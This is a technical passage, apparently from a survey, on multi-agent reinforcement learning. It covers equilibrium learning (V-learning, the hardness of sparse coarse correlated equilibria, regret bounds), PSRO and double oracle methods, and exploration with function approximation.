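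The number of episodes is still about $SAH^5/\epsilon^2$ for a CCE and about $SA^2H^5/\epsilon^2$ for a correlated equilibrium. The bound on how much an agent could gain by deviating within a single stage improves, but only slightly. With ten actions and ten steps left, the guaranteed improvement is about 2% of the worst-case bound, because the immediate reward is at most a tenth of the maximum remaining reward and the aggregate gives no direct information about the rest. If the aggregate also lets agents predict future values accurately, a variant of the method halves the worst-case bound for games with at least 13 actions per agent.

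In a simulated fishing game with two agents, two states and two steps, Huang and colleagues' agents settled at rewards of about 19.2 to 19.5 each and did better than independent Q-learners. But high rewards don't show that the agents had reached an equilibrium, because one of them might still have gained by deviating. Mu and colleagues measured the gain from deviating in a simulated electricity grid. It was smaller for their method than for earlier stage-based methods and general-purpose multi-agent algorithms, while users' rewards remained competitive.

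### In what sense the learners are independent

During learning, V-learning meets the strict definition of independence. An agent needs rough upper bounds on the numbers of agents and episodes to set its bonus, but both appear inside a logarithm, so a bad guess has little effect. All agents must also run the method over the same episodes.

The learners are no longer independent when they want to play the equilibrium, because every episode needs a new shared seed. With $10^8$ episodes of history and ten steps, a few hundred random bits are enough for each seed. Robots without a radio link could carry a long list of such bits that they agreed on beforehand. SPoCMAR needs a common list from the start. In the method by Mu and colleagues, the agents know their own payoffs and see a summary of the others' actions, so they are closer to uncoupled learners than to radically uncoupled ones.

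Some results for "decentralised" learning assume that agents have much more information. Yorulmaz and Basar (2025), in *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games*, use V-learning's step size and draw their final policy from the history in a similar way. After $T$ rounds, the most an agent can gain by deviating is proportional to $\log T/T$, which shrinks much faster than V-learning's $1/\sqrt{K}$. But in each round, two oracles give every agent the exact expected reward and next-state probabilities for each of its actions against the others' current policies. $T$ therefore counts rounds of computation, whereas $K$ counts episodes of experience. The constants are also large, so with ten agents, ten actions and ten steps, the theorem guarantees a gain of at most 1 only after about 270 billion rounds. In simulations of nine small random games, the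 agents converged at the predicted rate.

These guarantees don't determine which CCE the agents will find. In the game of being different, a shared coin gives twice the average reward of separate coin tosses, but either would satisfy the theorem. In general-sum games, the result need not be close to a Nash equilibrium. The guarantees also assume that every agent runs the method, so they don't apply to an agent whose partners do something else.

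They also don't cover how well the agents do during learning. An agent might have high regret over the $10^8$ episodes even though the final mixture is a CCE. Foster and colleagues proved that V-learning's policies during training can't guarantee every agent low regret, unless PPAD problems are easy to solve.

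## Can independent learners keep their regret low while they learn?

V-learning has no guarantee during training, which is a problem when training episodes count, as they do for trading programs that lose real money while they learn. Low regret would protect such agents. It would also make the shared seed unnecessary, because if every agent has low regret, the record of the run is already an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE).

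An agent can't count on low regret against arbitrary opponents. *Regret Minimization and Convergence to Equilibria in General-sum Markov Games* (Erez, Lancewicki and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier proofs that an agent may need about $2^H$ episodes before its average regret starts to fall, even if the opponent uses only Markov policies. For $H = 30$, that is about a billion episodes. These proofs rely on an opponent that changes its policy in awkward ways, so they don't rule out low regret when all agents run the same well-behaved algorithm. Hedge is such an algorithm for one-shot games, but Foster and colleagues proved that general Markov games have no efficient counterpart unless PPAD problems can be solved efficiently.

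### Mixtures of few product policies

Independent learners randomise separately, so they follow a product policy in every episode. If they have low regret over $T$ episodes, the mixture of their $T$ product policies is an approximate CCE. Foster and colleagues call such an equilibrium sparse when $T$ is small, for example polynomial in the size of the game. A proof that sparse CCEs are hard to find therefore applies to every independent learning method that reaches low regret in few episodes.

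The difficulty depends on how many product policies the mixture may contain. A mixture of one product policy is a Nash equilibrium, which is PPAD-hard to find. At the other extreme, Foster and colleagues write V-learning's output as a mixture of at most $K^{KHS+1}$ product policies, where $K$ is the number of training episodes. This bound is $3^7 = 2{,}187$ for the three-episode example in the previous section. For $10^8$ episodes, ten steps and 100 states, it has about 800 billion digits, although the run contains only $10^8$ product policies.

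The definition of a sparse CCE doesn't require the agents to learn independently, or to learn at all. A central computer could be given all the rules of the game, control every agent and choose the $T$ product policies in advance. The hardness results apply to this computer too, as long as the agents randomise separately in the run it outputs.

### Repeating a one-shot game

Foster and colleagues show that a fast method for finding sparse CCEs would also find Nash equilibria. They start from any two-player one-shot game with $n$ actions per player and build a Markov game in which the agents play it $H = n$ times per episode. The state records the two actions the agents have just played but does not affect rewards, which are the original payoffs divided by $H$.

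Matching pennies, where agent 1 wins when the coins match, shows why repetition matters. Suppose the agents play (heads, heads), (heads, tails), (tails, tails) and (tails, heads) over four episodes. If each episode is a one-shot game, each agent earns 0.5 on average and could not have earned more with a fixed action, so both have zero regret. Yet none of the four pairs is a Nash equilibrium.

Suppose each episode has ten steps, and the agents keep the same actions throughout an episode. Each agent earns an average of 5 per episode, without dividing by $H$. Agent 1 could earn 9.5 by guessing at the first step and then copying agent 2's last action. Its regret is therefore 4.5 per episode, and so is agent 2's. Cycling through bad policies keeps regret low in a one-shot game because neither agent can tell which policy the other is using, but over ten steps each agent can infer it from the other's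 first action.

In general, the deviating agent knows the $T$ policies in the run but not which one is in use in the current episode. It can find out as follows:

1. It gives each of the $T$ policies the same weight.
2. At each step, it forecasts the opponent's action by averaging the $T$ policies according to their weights.
3. It plays a best response to the forecast.
4. After seeing the opponent's action, it multiplies each policy's weight by the probability that the policy gave to that action.

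Several policies may be so similar that the agent can't tell them apart, but then their forecasts are similar too. If the forecast error is the largest difference in probability that the forecast and the true strategy give to any set of actions, its average over the $H$ steps is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln T}{2H}}.$$

With a million policies and 1,000 steps, this is about 0.08. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a best response to the forecast then earns at most 0.17 per step less than a best response to the true strategy.

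If the agents' strategies were far from equilibrium at most steps of most episodes, at least one agent could therefore gain a lot by forecasting and responding. In a low-regret run, no agent can gain that much, so at some state and step of some episode the two strategies must form an approximate Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game. A computer can find this equilibrium by checking all $HST$ pairs of strategies in the run. If it could also produce the run in polynomial time, it could find the equilibrium in polynomial time.

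The argument fails once $T$ is exponential in the number of steps. In the ten-step version of matching pennies, each agent has $2^{10}$ sequences of heads and tails, so there are $4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576$ pairs of sequences. Suppose the agents play each pair in exactly one episode. Whatever the opponent did before, its next action is then heads in half of the matching episodes and tails in the other half, as if it tossed a fair coin at every step. Both agents therefore have zero regret, although they never randomise.

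Under the exponential-time hypothesis for PPAD, the result also holds for a fixed error and for runs of quasi-polynomial length.

### Punishment and the kibitzer

So far, the agents have used a Markov policy in each episode. With history-dependent policies, they could punish an agent that deviates. If agent 1 exploited agent 2's predictable play, agent 2 could notice and spend the rest of the episode keeping agent 1's reward as low as possible. The deviation might then not increase agent 1's total reward, even if the original strategies were far from a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game.

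Littman and Stone used threats of this kind in a polynomial-time algorithm that finds an exact Nash equilibrium of any two-player game that repeats forever, and Foster and colleagues note that the idea extends to a finite number of rounds. Repeating a two-player game therefore can't be enough to prove hardness when policies may depend on history.

Foster and colleagues use a 2008 construction by Borgs and co-authors to add a third player, called the kibitzer, a Yiddish word for an onlooker who gives advice. At each step, the kibitzer names one of the other two agents and an action. It receives whatever that agent would have gained in the one-shot game by switching to the named action, and the agent loses the same amount. The other agent's payoff is zero.

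Suppose the one-shot game is Chicken. If both drivers swerve, each would earn 6, and a driver who drove on instead would earn 7. The kibitzer can tell driver 1 to drive on, and then the kibitzer gains the difference of 1 and driver 1 loses 1. If driver 1 drives on and driver 2 swerves, neither could do better by switching, so the kibitzer can earn at most 0. The drivers receive only these transfers, not the payoffs of Chicken, but the transfers give them a reason to play an equilibrium of Chicken.

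The other agents can't punish the kibitzer, because it can recommend a best response to whatever strategies they use and earn at least 0. Each of them can also avoid losses by playing a best response, because the kibitzer then can't gain from any advice. The three rewards always add up to zero, so in an approximate CCE each player earns about 0. If the first two agents usually played far from a Nash equilibrium, the kibitzer could infer from their actions which policy was in use and earn a positive reward from its advice. That would contradict the CCE condition, so their play must often be close to a Nash equilibrium.

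The hardness result extends to history-dependent policies in three-player games, assuming that PPAD problems have no fast randomised algorithm and that each policy's next action can be computed in polynomial time. Foster and colleagues left open whether the problem is also hard for two players with history-dependent policies, and this still appears unresolved.

### Many agents and an unknown game

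These results assume the algorithm knows the game and has limited computing power. Foster and colleagues also consider an algorithm with unlimited computing power that must learn the game's rules. It can query any state, step and joint action, and it receives every agent's reward and the exact probabilities of the next state. Agents that learn by playing get much less information, since they see only the outcomes of the actions they take.

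In some games with $m$ players, an algorithm needs $2^{\Omega(m)}$ queries to produce a run in which every agent's average regret is below a small constant divided by $m$, unless the run is exponentially long. Here $\Omega(m)$ is a quantity that grows at least in proportion to $m$. The numbers of states, steps and actions per player in these games grow only polynomially with $m$. The result doesn't depend on any assumption about PPAD, and it applies to centralised algorithms as well.

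The bound matters little for games with a few players, where an algorithm can measure every reward and transition probability. For many players, it shows a sharp difference from one-shot games, where independent learners with $n$ actions each can keep their regret over $T$ rounds to about $\sqrt{Tn}$, regardless of the number of players.

V-learning finds a CCE with a number of episodes that hardly depends on $m$, so discovering the rules of the game can't be the whole obstacle. The difference is that its final policy uses shared random bits. If agents may share random bits during the run, they can also keep their regret low:

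1. They run V-learning for the first $N$ of $T$ episodes, which adds at most about $N$ to the regret if rewards add up to at most 1 per episode.
2. They play the resulting CCE for the remaining episodes, where each adds about $1/\sqrt{N}$, ignoring factors that depend on the size of the game.

The total $N + T/\sqrt{N}$ is smallest when $N$ is about $T^{2/3}$, which gives a regret of about $T^{2/3}$. Over a million episodes, the agents would learn for 10,000 and then play an equilibrium with an error of about 0.01. Low regret is therefore hard because the agents must randomise separately.

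### Regret against policies without memory

The deviating agent in the repeated game needs a memory, which suggests an easier goal. Agents could measure their regret only against Markov policies.

Foster and colleagues give an example in which a policy with memory earns more than any Markov policy. The game has one state and two steps. Agent 1 earns 0.5 at the first step if agent 2 plays action 1, whatever agent 1 does, and 0.5 at the second step if the two actions match. Agent 2 picks an action at random at the first step and repeats it at the second. Every Markov policy of agent 1 earns 0.5 on average. But agent 1 can tell from its first reward what agent 2 played, so a policy with memory can always match at the second step and earn 0.75 on average.

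Even regret against Markov policies is hard to control when several agents are learning. Let $\mu$ be an alternative policy. The agent's regret against $\mu$ is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{x} d_t(x)\, g_t(x),$$

where $x$ runs over all combinations of state and time step. The weight $d_t(x)$ is the probability that $\mu$ would have reached $x$ in episode $t$, and $g_t(x)$ is how much the agent would have gained by following $\mu$ at $x$ and its own policy afterwards. The agent can't observe the weights, which change whenever the other agents change their policies.

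Suppose that in some state, going left is better than going right by 1 in the first 50 episodes and worse by 1 in the next 50. An agent that always goes right has no regret against going left if all 100 episodes count equally. But if $\mu$ would have reached this state only in the first 50, the agent's regret is 50.

Erez and colleagues deal with this by making every agent change its policy slowly, so that the weights also drift slowly. Their 2022 paper states that regret against Markov policies grows like $T^{3/4}$ if agents see the exact values of all their actions after each episode. If they see only their own losses, it grows like $T^{8/9}$, provided that every state has at least some fixed probability of occurring whatever the agents do. Ignoring constants, reaching an average regret of 0.1 takes 10,000 episodes in the first case and a billion in the second.

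Two 2026 papers describe the result more narrowly. Yorulmaz and colleagues, citing a 2025 revision, say it covers games in which agents affect each other's losses but not which state comes next. D'Andrea and Light (2026), in *Equilibrium in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, report that the result requires an extra condition on the policies agents produce while learning. Yorulmaz and colleagues also list as an open problem whether efficient independent learners exist when agents are restricted to Markov policies. It is therefore safer not to rely on the 2022 rates for general Markov games.

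The weights are easier to handle if one agent controls all transitions. Farina and colleagues point out that another agent's policy has no effect on which states occur, so $d_t$ is the same for that agent's actual policy and for any alternative. The controller affects the states, but its total reward is a linear function of how often it takes each action in each state, so it can apply a no-regret method for linear rewards to these frequencies. Regret here is measured against stationary Markov policies. Foster and colleagues' hard games don't have this structure, because their states record both agents' actions.

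### A different learning speed for each step

Yorulmaz and colleagues return to the stricter standard and compare each agent with every history-dependent policy. Their algorithm is a form of mirror descent, which repeatedly shifts probability towards better actions while limiting how far the policy moves. In every state and at every step $h$, each agent keeps a set of reference probabilities and does the following in each episode:

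1. It starts from the reference probabilities, shifts them towards the actions that had the lowest expected costs in the previous episode, and plays the result.
2. It learns the expected cost of each of its actions in this episode.
3. It updates the reference probabilities using these new costs.

The new idea is to use a different learning rate at each step of the episode:

$$\eta_h = \eta_0\, T^{-\alpha_h}, \qquad \alpha_h = \frac{3(H-h)+1}{3H+1}.$$

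For $H = 2$ and ten million episodes, the learning rate is $10^{-4}\eta_0$ at the first step and $10^{-1}\eta_0$ at the second. Policies at the first step affect which states the agents reach at the second, so they change the weights in the regret formula. The learning rate is 1,000 times higher at the second step, so the agents can keep up with these changes.

In general, the learning rates at neighbouring steps differ by a factor of $T^{3/(3H+1)}$, and the average regret shrinks like the inverse of this factor:

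$$\text{average regret} \lesssim T^{-3/(3H+1)}.$$

The rates can't be spread out much further. An agent with a learning rate far below $1/T$ would hardly learn anything in $T$ episodes, and a rate far above 1 would make its policy unstable. Longer episodes require more learning rates within the same range, so the gaps between them shrink.

The table shows how many episodes this rate requires, leaving out constants.

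| Steps per episode | Average regret 0.1 | Average regret 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 215 | 46,000 |
| 5 | 220,000 | $5 \times 10^{10}$ |
| 10 | $2 \times 10^{10}$ | $5 \times 10^{20}$ |
| 20 | $2 \times 10^{20}$ | $5 \times 10^{40}$ |

With ten steps, halving the error takes about 1,300 times as many episodes, while V-learning would need four times as many. The constants raise the number of episodes much further. For two agents with ten actions each and ten steps, the theorem guarantees an average regret of 0.1 only after more than $10^{59}$ episodes. However, the bound doesn't depend on the number of states and grows only with the logarithm of the number of actions.

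These figures are for full feedback, which gives agents the exact expected costs. With partial feedback, the agents repeat the same policies for a block of episodes and estimate the costs from what they observe. Every agent has to keep exploring all its actions, and the game must be one in which this exploration reaches every state with at least some fixed probability. Estimating the costs multiplies the number of episodes by about $1/\epsilon^3$, ignoring other factors, so the figure for ten steps and an error of 0.1 rises from $2 \times 10^{10}$ to $2 \times 10^{13}$.

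In simulations of four small games, including a routing problem and a three-player game about contributing to a public good, the agents did better than these bounds suggest. The largest gain from deviating fell in all four games, over 1,000 episodes with full feedback and 500,000 with partial feedback. But every state in these games occurs at least 5% of the time whatever policies the agents use, which makes exploration easy.

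### Discounted games and a matching kind of hardness

For discounted games, Yorulmaz and colleagues use a cut-off like the one in the first section. For an error of $\epsilon$, they run their algorithm for

$$L = \left\lceil \frac{\ln\big(2/((1-\gamma)\epsilon)\big)}{\ln(1/\gamma)} \right\rceil$$

steps per episode, which leaves at most $\epsilon/2$ for the costs after that. With costs of up to 1 per step and $\epsilon = 0.1$, this is 6 steps for $\gamma = 0.5$ and 117 steps for $\gamma = 0.95$. The corresponding numbers of episodes, before constants, are about 170 million and $10^{153}$.

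For a fixed $\gamma$, the number of steps grows only with $\log(1/\epsilon)$, so the number of episodes is quasi-polynomial in $1/\epsilon$. This growth is much slower than exponential, but there can still be too many episodes to run in practice, as the example for $\gamma = 0.95$ shows.

Yorulmaz and colleagues also prove that, under the exponential-time hypothesis for PPAD, no polynomial-time algorithm can find sparse CCEs of discounted games if the permitted error shrinks polynomially as the game grows. They adapt the repeated game of Foster and colleagues. The deviating agent needs a number of steps proportional to $\ln T$ to identify one of $T$ policies, so about $\log n$ steps are enough if $T$ is polynomial in the number of actions $n$. Discounting multiplies payoffs at the last of these steps by $\gamma^{\log n}$, which is polynomially small in $n$, so the permitted error must be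 polynomially small too.

Together, the algorithm and the hardness result show that the complexity is more than polynomial, but can be quasi-polynomial under the stated conditions. The exact exponent is still unknown.

The hardness result of Yorulmaz and colleagues applies to mixtures of polynomially many product policies, which are what independent learners produce. They summarise it as hardness of computing a CCE in discounted games, which is too broad. As an earlier section showed, backward induction on a shortened game finds a CCE in polynomial time if the policy may change with the time step and the agents share a signal.

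### What ordinary learners approach

In practice, most independent learners use actor-critic or policy-gradient methods rather than V-learning or carefully spaced learning rates, and their policies may never converge. D'Andrea and Light ask what kind of equilibrium describes how such learners play.

They study agents that follow one stationary policy at a time but keep revising it. In a single continuing run, what has happened doesn't determine the usual regret. If agent 1 had used another policy, the run would have gone through other states and the other agents would have learned different things, so working out what agent 1 would have earned requires knowing how the others would have learned.

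D'Andrea and Light therefore change only one action at a time. Suppose agent $i$ is in state $s$ at time $t$. Let $g_{i,t}(s,b)$ be what it would gain by choosing action $b$ now if everyone, including agent $i$, then followed the current joint policy forever. Their measure, adaptive Markov coarse regret, is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i}\sum_{s}\max\Big(0,\ \max_b \sum_{t:\, s_t = s} g_{i,t}(s,b)\Big).$$

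The usual regret weights each state by how often the alternative policy would have reached it, which is unknown. This measure instead weights states by how often they were actually visited. To keep it low, each agent needs only low regret in every state it visits and accurate estimates of the value of the current joint policy, and ordinary methods already aim for both.

If this regret goes to zero in the learning methods that D'Andrea and Light study, the record of play approaches what they call a Markov Bayes coarse correlated equilibrium. It works as follows:

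1. A mediator draws a stationary product policy from a lottery.
2. A state is drawn according to how often that policy visits each state.
3. The agents see the state but not the policy.
4. Each agent either lets the policy choose its current action or commits to a fixed action instead.
5. From the next state on, everyone follows the policy that the mediator drew.

The lottery is an equilibrium if no agent gains on average by committing to a fixed action in any state that can occur. In a game with one state, this is an ordinary CCE. If the lottery always draws the same policy and every state can occur, it is a Nash equilibrium in stationary policies.

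D'Andrea and Light prove that, under mild conditions on exploration, two kinds of learner approach this set in every finite discounted game. Their policy-gradient agents see only the states and their own actions and rewards, and they update at the end of each episode. Their regret falls at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the number of episodes, so reaching an error of 0.1 takes about 1,000 episodes, ignoring constants.

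Their actor-critic agents learn along a single run and also see each other's actions. The guaranteed rate is much slower, because the agents may have to explore simultaneously for several steps in a row to reach a particular state and joint action. With $N$ agents, and states that are at most $d$ steps apart under random play, the error falls like $T^{-r}$ for any $r$ below

$$\frac{1}{2N(d+1)+4}.$$

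For two agents and $d = 3$, this is 1/20, so an error of 0.1 takes about $10^{20}$ time steps, before constants.

An investment game illustrates the result. In each period, conditions are good or bad. Each of two agents earns 1 when conditions are good, and investing costs 0.5. Bad conditions become good with probability 1/3 if one agent invests, 2/3 if both do, and 0 if neither does. Good conditions last for another period with probability 3/4, whatever the agents do. With $\gamma = 0.8$, an agent wants to invest in bad conditions only if the other invests less than half the time. In a stationary Nash equilibrium, therefore, either one agent always invests in bad conditions and the other never does, or both invest half the time. The stationary Markov CCEs lead to the same investment probabilities.

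The new concept allows more outcomes. Suppose the lottery draws one of two policies with equal probability. In one, only agent 1 invests, and it does so two thirds of the time. In the other, only agent 2 invests, also two thirds of the time. Neither policy is an equilibrium by itself. But an agent that doesn't know which policy was drawn gains nothing by committing to invest, and loses by committing not to. Learners whose policies drift between the two would therefore have no regret of this kind, just as learners in a one-shot game can have no regret while their strategies keep changing.

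### What the weaker equilibrium permits

An agent in the investment game could watch how often the other invests and infer which policy the mediator drew. If it were the one investing two thirds of the time, it would gain by investing every time. The new equilibrium does not account for such inferences, which make low regret hard to achieve in the repeated game by Foster and colleagues.

It also ignores deviations that raise an agent's return only if the agent changes its behaviour in several states. Consider a single agent with $\gamma = 0.9$. In state X it can stay, which earns 1, or move to state Y, which earns nothing. In Y it can return to X, which earns nothing, or work, which earns 10 and keeps it in Y. Suppose its policy is to stay in X and to return from Y. Moving once would then earn nothing for two steps, so no single change of action in X raises its return. Y never occurs in continuing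 play, and the equilibrium condition doesn't apply there. The policy therefore qualifies as an equilibrium with a value of 10, although moving to Y and working would have a value of 90.

The actor-critic learners would avoid this trap, because they keep exploring and their average regret also vanishes in states they rarely visit. The episodic version of the concept also rules it out if some episodes start in Y. But in general, an agent may still gain by permanently switching to another policy, because that would change how often it visits each state.

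The gap is small when each agent has little influence on the next state. In a traffic network, for example, one driver's route hardly affects tomorrow's congestion. D'Andrea and Light consider games with $N$ agents in which the next state depends on an equally weighted average of everyone's actions. They prove that the learners' average behaviour in each state is then close to a stationary Markov CCE, with an error proportional to $1/N$ for a fixed discount factor. The result requires the agents' value estimates to be accurate and, in the episodic version, every state to be a possible starting state. Finding a stationary Markov CCE is PPAD-hard in general, even with two players, but in these games ordinary learners get close to one if there are enough of them.

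## Which oracles do methods for very large games need?

V-learning and SPoCMAR store separate numbers for every state, which is impossible in many games. Twenty robots on a grid of 100 cells have $100^{20} = 10^{40}$ possible arrangements, so they will hardly ever see the same state twice. They have to generalise from the states they have seen to similar ones, so they represent values or policies by functions with far fewer parameters than the game has states. The simplest is a linear function $\phi(s,a)^\top\theta$, where $\phi(s,a)$ lists $d$ features of the state and action, such as the distance to the nearest item, and $\theta$ contains one learned weight for each feature. Neural networks are the usual choice in practice.

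Some methods for large games build up a short list of policies and assume an oracle that finds a best response to any mixture of them. Others assume an oracle that searches a huge class of functions for the most promising one that fits the data. Both kinds often also need an equilibrium solver, as Nash Q-learning does.

### Double oracle

McMahan, Gordon and Blum introduced the double oracle algorithm for two-player games in 2003. Each agent starts with a list that contains a single policy, and the algorithm repeats these steps:

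1. A solver finds a Nash equilibrium of the small game in which each agent may choose only policies from its own list.
2. For each agent, an oracle searches all policies of the full game for a best response to the other agent's equilibrium mixture.
3. If neither response earns more than the agent's current mixture, the algorithm stops. Otherwise it adds the responses to the lists.

When it stops, the mixtures are a Nash equilibrium of the full game, because the oracle has considered every possible deviation. In rock-paper-scissors, if both players start with rock, the algorithm runs as follows:

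| Round | Both lists | Equilibrium of the small game | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Rock | Paper |
| 2 | Rock, paper | Paper | Scissors |
| 3 | Rock, paper, scissors | One third each | No action gains anything |

The lists end up containing every action, so the algorithm saves no work. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that this is unavoidable here, since the only equilibrium uses all three actions. The algorithm is attractive when an equilibrium needs only a few of a vast number of policies. Zhang and Sandholm (2024) write in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* that versions of it reach strong play within tens or hundreds of rounds in games as large as Barrage Stratego and StarCraft.

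But Zhang and Sandholm also prove that the algorithm can be extremely slow even when an equilibrium needs only one policy per player. In their example, two players each pick a number. The player with the larger number wins 1 point from the other, or 2 points if the number is larger by exactly 1. Both players should pick the largest number available. But the best response to a list whose largest number is 57 is never more than 58, so the largest number on the lists rises by at most 1 per round. If the players write their numbers in binary, one digit per step, without seeing each other's digits, a 20-step game has about a million possible numbers. From random starting numbers, the algorithm needs at least about 350,000 rounds on average.

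In a fully observed version, the larger number always wins 1 point. Every larger number is a best response, and the algorithm is as slow as before if the oracle always returns the smallest of them. Backward induction would solve this version with one linear program per state, and the number of states grows linearly with the number of digits. The slowness therefore comes from the algorithm, not the difficulty of the game.

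### Reinforcement learning as the oracle

A large game has too many policies to search exactly for a best response. Lanctot and colleagues therefore use reinforcement learning to train an approximate one, in a method they call policy-space response oracles (PSRO). In each episode, one agent learns while the others play policies drawn from their current mixtures. These policies don't change during training, so the learner faces a fixed single-agent problem that any single-agent algorithm can work on.

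That problem is still hard to solve exactly. The other agents draw a policy at the start of each episode, so the best response may need memory (see the first section). Zhang and Sandholm classify the oracle's task as a partially observed decision problem. Solving such problems exactly is PSPACE-complete in general, and theorists believe that PSPACE-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones. The task is easy if the game is small enough for tables and each of the other agents uses a single Markov policy.

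PSRO finds an $\epsilon$-approximate equilibrium if its oracle is guaranteed to come within $\epsilon$ of the best response. Deep reinforcement learning gives no such guarantee, so when training finds no improvement, there may be none, or the training may have failed. *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (2026) therefore calls the result an "empirical equilibrium". In that game, the designers can sometimes check the result without relying on training. The attacker chooses from a finite library, so the computer can try every option. The defending side can't do better than zero captures, so a defence that allows none must be a best response. If the estimated payoffs are accurate, a solution with zero captures is a true equilibrium of the game studied.

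### The small game still needs a solver

PSRO doesn't have to model joint actions, because each learner chooses only its own action. But it needs a table of how the policies on the lists perform against each other, which it fills by simulating episodes. With $n$ agents and $K$ policies each, this table has $K^n$ entries per agent. Five agents with 20 policies each have 3.2 million combinations.

The solver then works on this table. As in Nash Q-learning, finding a Nash equilibrium is easy in two-player zero-sum games but PPAD-hard in general-sum ones. Lanctot and colleagues use approximate solvers such as Hedge, and they keep some probability on every policy in the list so that the next response doesn't specialise too much. *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (Muller, Omidshafiei and colleagues, 2019) uses AlphaRank, which scores combinations of policies by how much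 time an evolutionary process would spend at each. A solver can also use a linear program to find a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) of the table. If no agent's best response to the others in the full game earns more than following this equilibrium, it is also a CCE of the full game.

Different solvers turn the same loop into other familiar methods. If the solver always picks the latest finished policies, the agents take turns responding to each other. If it gives all past policies equal weight, the method is fictitious play. If each agent responds to the others' current policies while all the agents are still learning, the result is independent reinforcement learning.

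### Who has to see whose policies

To train a response, an agent needs opponents that play the frozen policies, but it doesn't need to know their rewards or how their networks work. Someone still has to store all the policies, run the matches and compute the mixtures, so PSRO is a form of centralised training, even though a single-agent method trains each response. In a two-player zero-sum game, the agents can play separately afterwards, each drawing a policy from its own mixture.

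Lanctot and colleagues also describe a parallel version, deep cognitive hierarchies, that needs no payoff table. It fixes the number of levels in advance and runs one process for each agent at each level. Each process trains one policy and regularly loads copies of the other agents' policies and mixtures from a central disk. It adjusts its own agent's mixture using only the payoffs it samples. With five agents and 20 levels there are 100 processes, and each stores at most 100 policies and 100 probabilities. The copies are always slightly out of date, so the method only approximates PSRO.

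Their laser-tag experiments show how much this exchange of policies can help. They trained pairs of independent learners several times with different random seeds, then paired agents from different runs. Agents with unfamiliar partners lost 34%, 63% and 72% of their reward on the three maps, and lost the most on the map where each agent saw the least of its surroundings. With ten levels of the parallel method, the losses were 5.5%, 8% and 15%. Independent learners lost almost nothing in an apple-gathering game that didn't require coordination.

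### Recent variants

Much recent work is about which policy to add next. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, prove a limit on solvers that use only the small game's payoffs. For every such solver and every $N$, there is a zero-sum game with $N$ policies in which the loop either never reaches an equilibrium or has to add all the policies first, even with an exact oracle. A better choice of mixtures would reach an equilibrium that uses $S$ policies after at most $S+2$ additions.

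The method trains responses to several mixtures. For each response, it estimates how exploitable the best mixture would be against all opponents in the full game if that response were added to the list, and it adds the response with the lowest estimate. It also adds the opponent it trained to make that estimate. On 13-card Goofspiel, the estimated exploitability after about 154 million steps was 0.046, compared with 0.193 for PSRO with a Nash solver and 0.132 for the best of the other methods. On the much smaller Kuhn poker, PSRO with a Nash solver did about as well or slightly better. The method relies on properties of two-player zero-sum games, and extending it to general-sum games is an open problem.

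*Virtual Double Oracle* (Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki, 2026) improves the solver instead. In the earlier online double oracle, agents run Hedge on their lists while the lists grow, but adding a policy resets all the weights to be equal. Virtual Double Oracle gives a new policy the weight it would have had if it had been on the list from the start. This takes little computation, because a policy's total past loss is the number of rounds times its loss against the opponent's average strategy. If two old policies have weights 2 and 1 and the new one would have had weight 3, the agent plays them with probabilities 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2.

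With $k$ policies and $T$ rounds, the bound on exploitability falls from about $\sqrt{k \ln k/T}$ to $\sqrt{k/T}$, provided that the total penalty for inserting policies grows at most linearly with $k$. For 100 policies, the new bound is about half the old one. It covers only deviations to policies already on the lists, so the guarantee for the full game still depends on the oracle. The method also needs more information than online double oracle, in which each agent sees only its own losses. Here a central solver has access to both agents' mixtures and keeps their averages.

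Other variants reduce the work needed for the oracle or the table. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Simulation-Free PSRO* that simulating matches took most of the running time, so their method drops the simulations and keeps a limited window of policies. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) trains responses on joint experience. In *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), a language model writes the response as a program that people can read. None of these changes guarantees in general that the response is nearly optimal. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this issue by testing new solvers with an exact oracle, so that training noise can't distort the comparison.

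### Searching for an optimistic explanation

PSRO's loop doesn't say how the agents should explore an unfamiliar game. Theoretical work usually handles exploration by optimism. Jin, Liu and Yu (2021), in *The Power of Exploiter*, give a method for two-player zero-sum Markov games in which the agents start with a class of candidate value functions $f(s,a,b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the two players' actions. It works roughly as follows:

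1. The learner keeps every candidate that fits the data, meaning that its value for each step roughly equals the observed reward plus its value for the next state.
2. Among these, it finds the candidate that promises the main player the most, and the main player uses that candidate's minimax policy.
3. A second player, the exploiter, looks for the response that appears to hurt this policy the most.
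4. They play an episode, and the learner discards the candidates that no longer fit.

If the optimistic estimate holds even against the exploiter, the main player's policy is close to a Nash equilibrium. If not, the data contradict the estimate and the learner can rule out some candidates.

The number of episodes depends on how often this can happen. One measure is the Eluder dimension, which is roughly the length of the longest sequence of situations in which candidates that agree on all earlier situations can still disagree on the next one. It is about the number of entries for a table and about the number of features for linear functions. For linear games with $H$ steps, $d$ features and total rewards of at most 1, the method needs about $H^2d^2/\epsilon^2$ episodes, regardless of the number of states. With 10 steps, 50 features and $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is 25 million episodes, ignoring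 constants and logarithms.

The guarantee requires the class to contain the relevant true values, and a second class to contain the result of applying one step of value iteration to any candidate. It does not cover the computation needed for the search in step 2, which is the main difficulty. If a network has 100 weights and each can take ten values, the class contains $10^{100}$ functions. The number of episodes grows only with the logarithm of this number, which is about 230, but checking every function is infeasible. Jin, Liu and Yu note that nobody has an efficient algorithm for general function classes, even for a single agent.

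Earlier methods use a shortcut for linear games. They fit the weights by regression and add a bonus for unfamiliar combinations of features, which gives an upper and a lower estimate of every joint action's value. The agents then play an equilibrium of the one-shot game formed by the two estimates. This game is no longer zero-sum, so finding a Nash equilibrium would again require the intractable solver, but a CCE is enough and a linear program can find it. The shortcut fails for many other function classes, because adding the bonus can produce a function outside the class.

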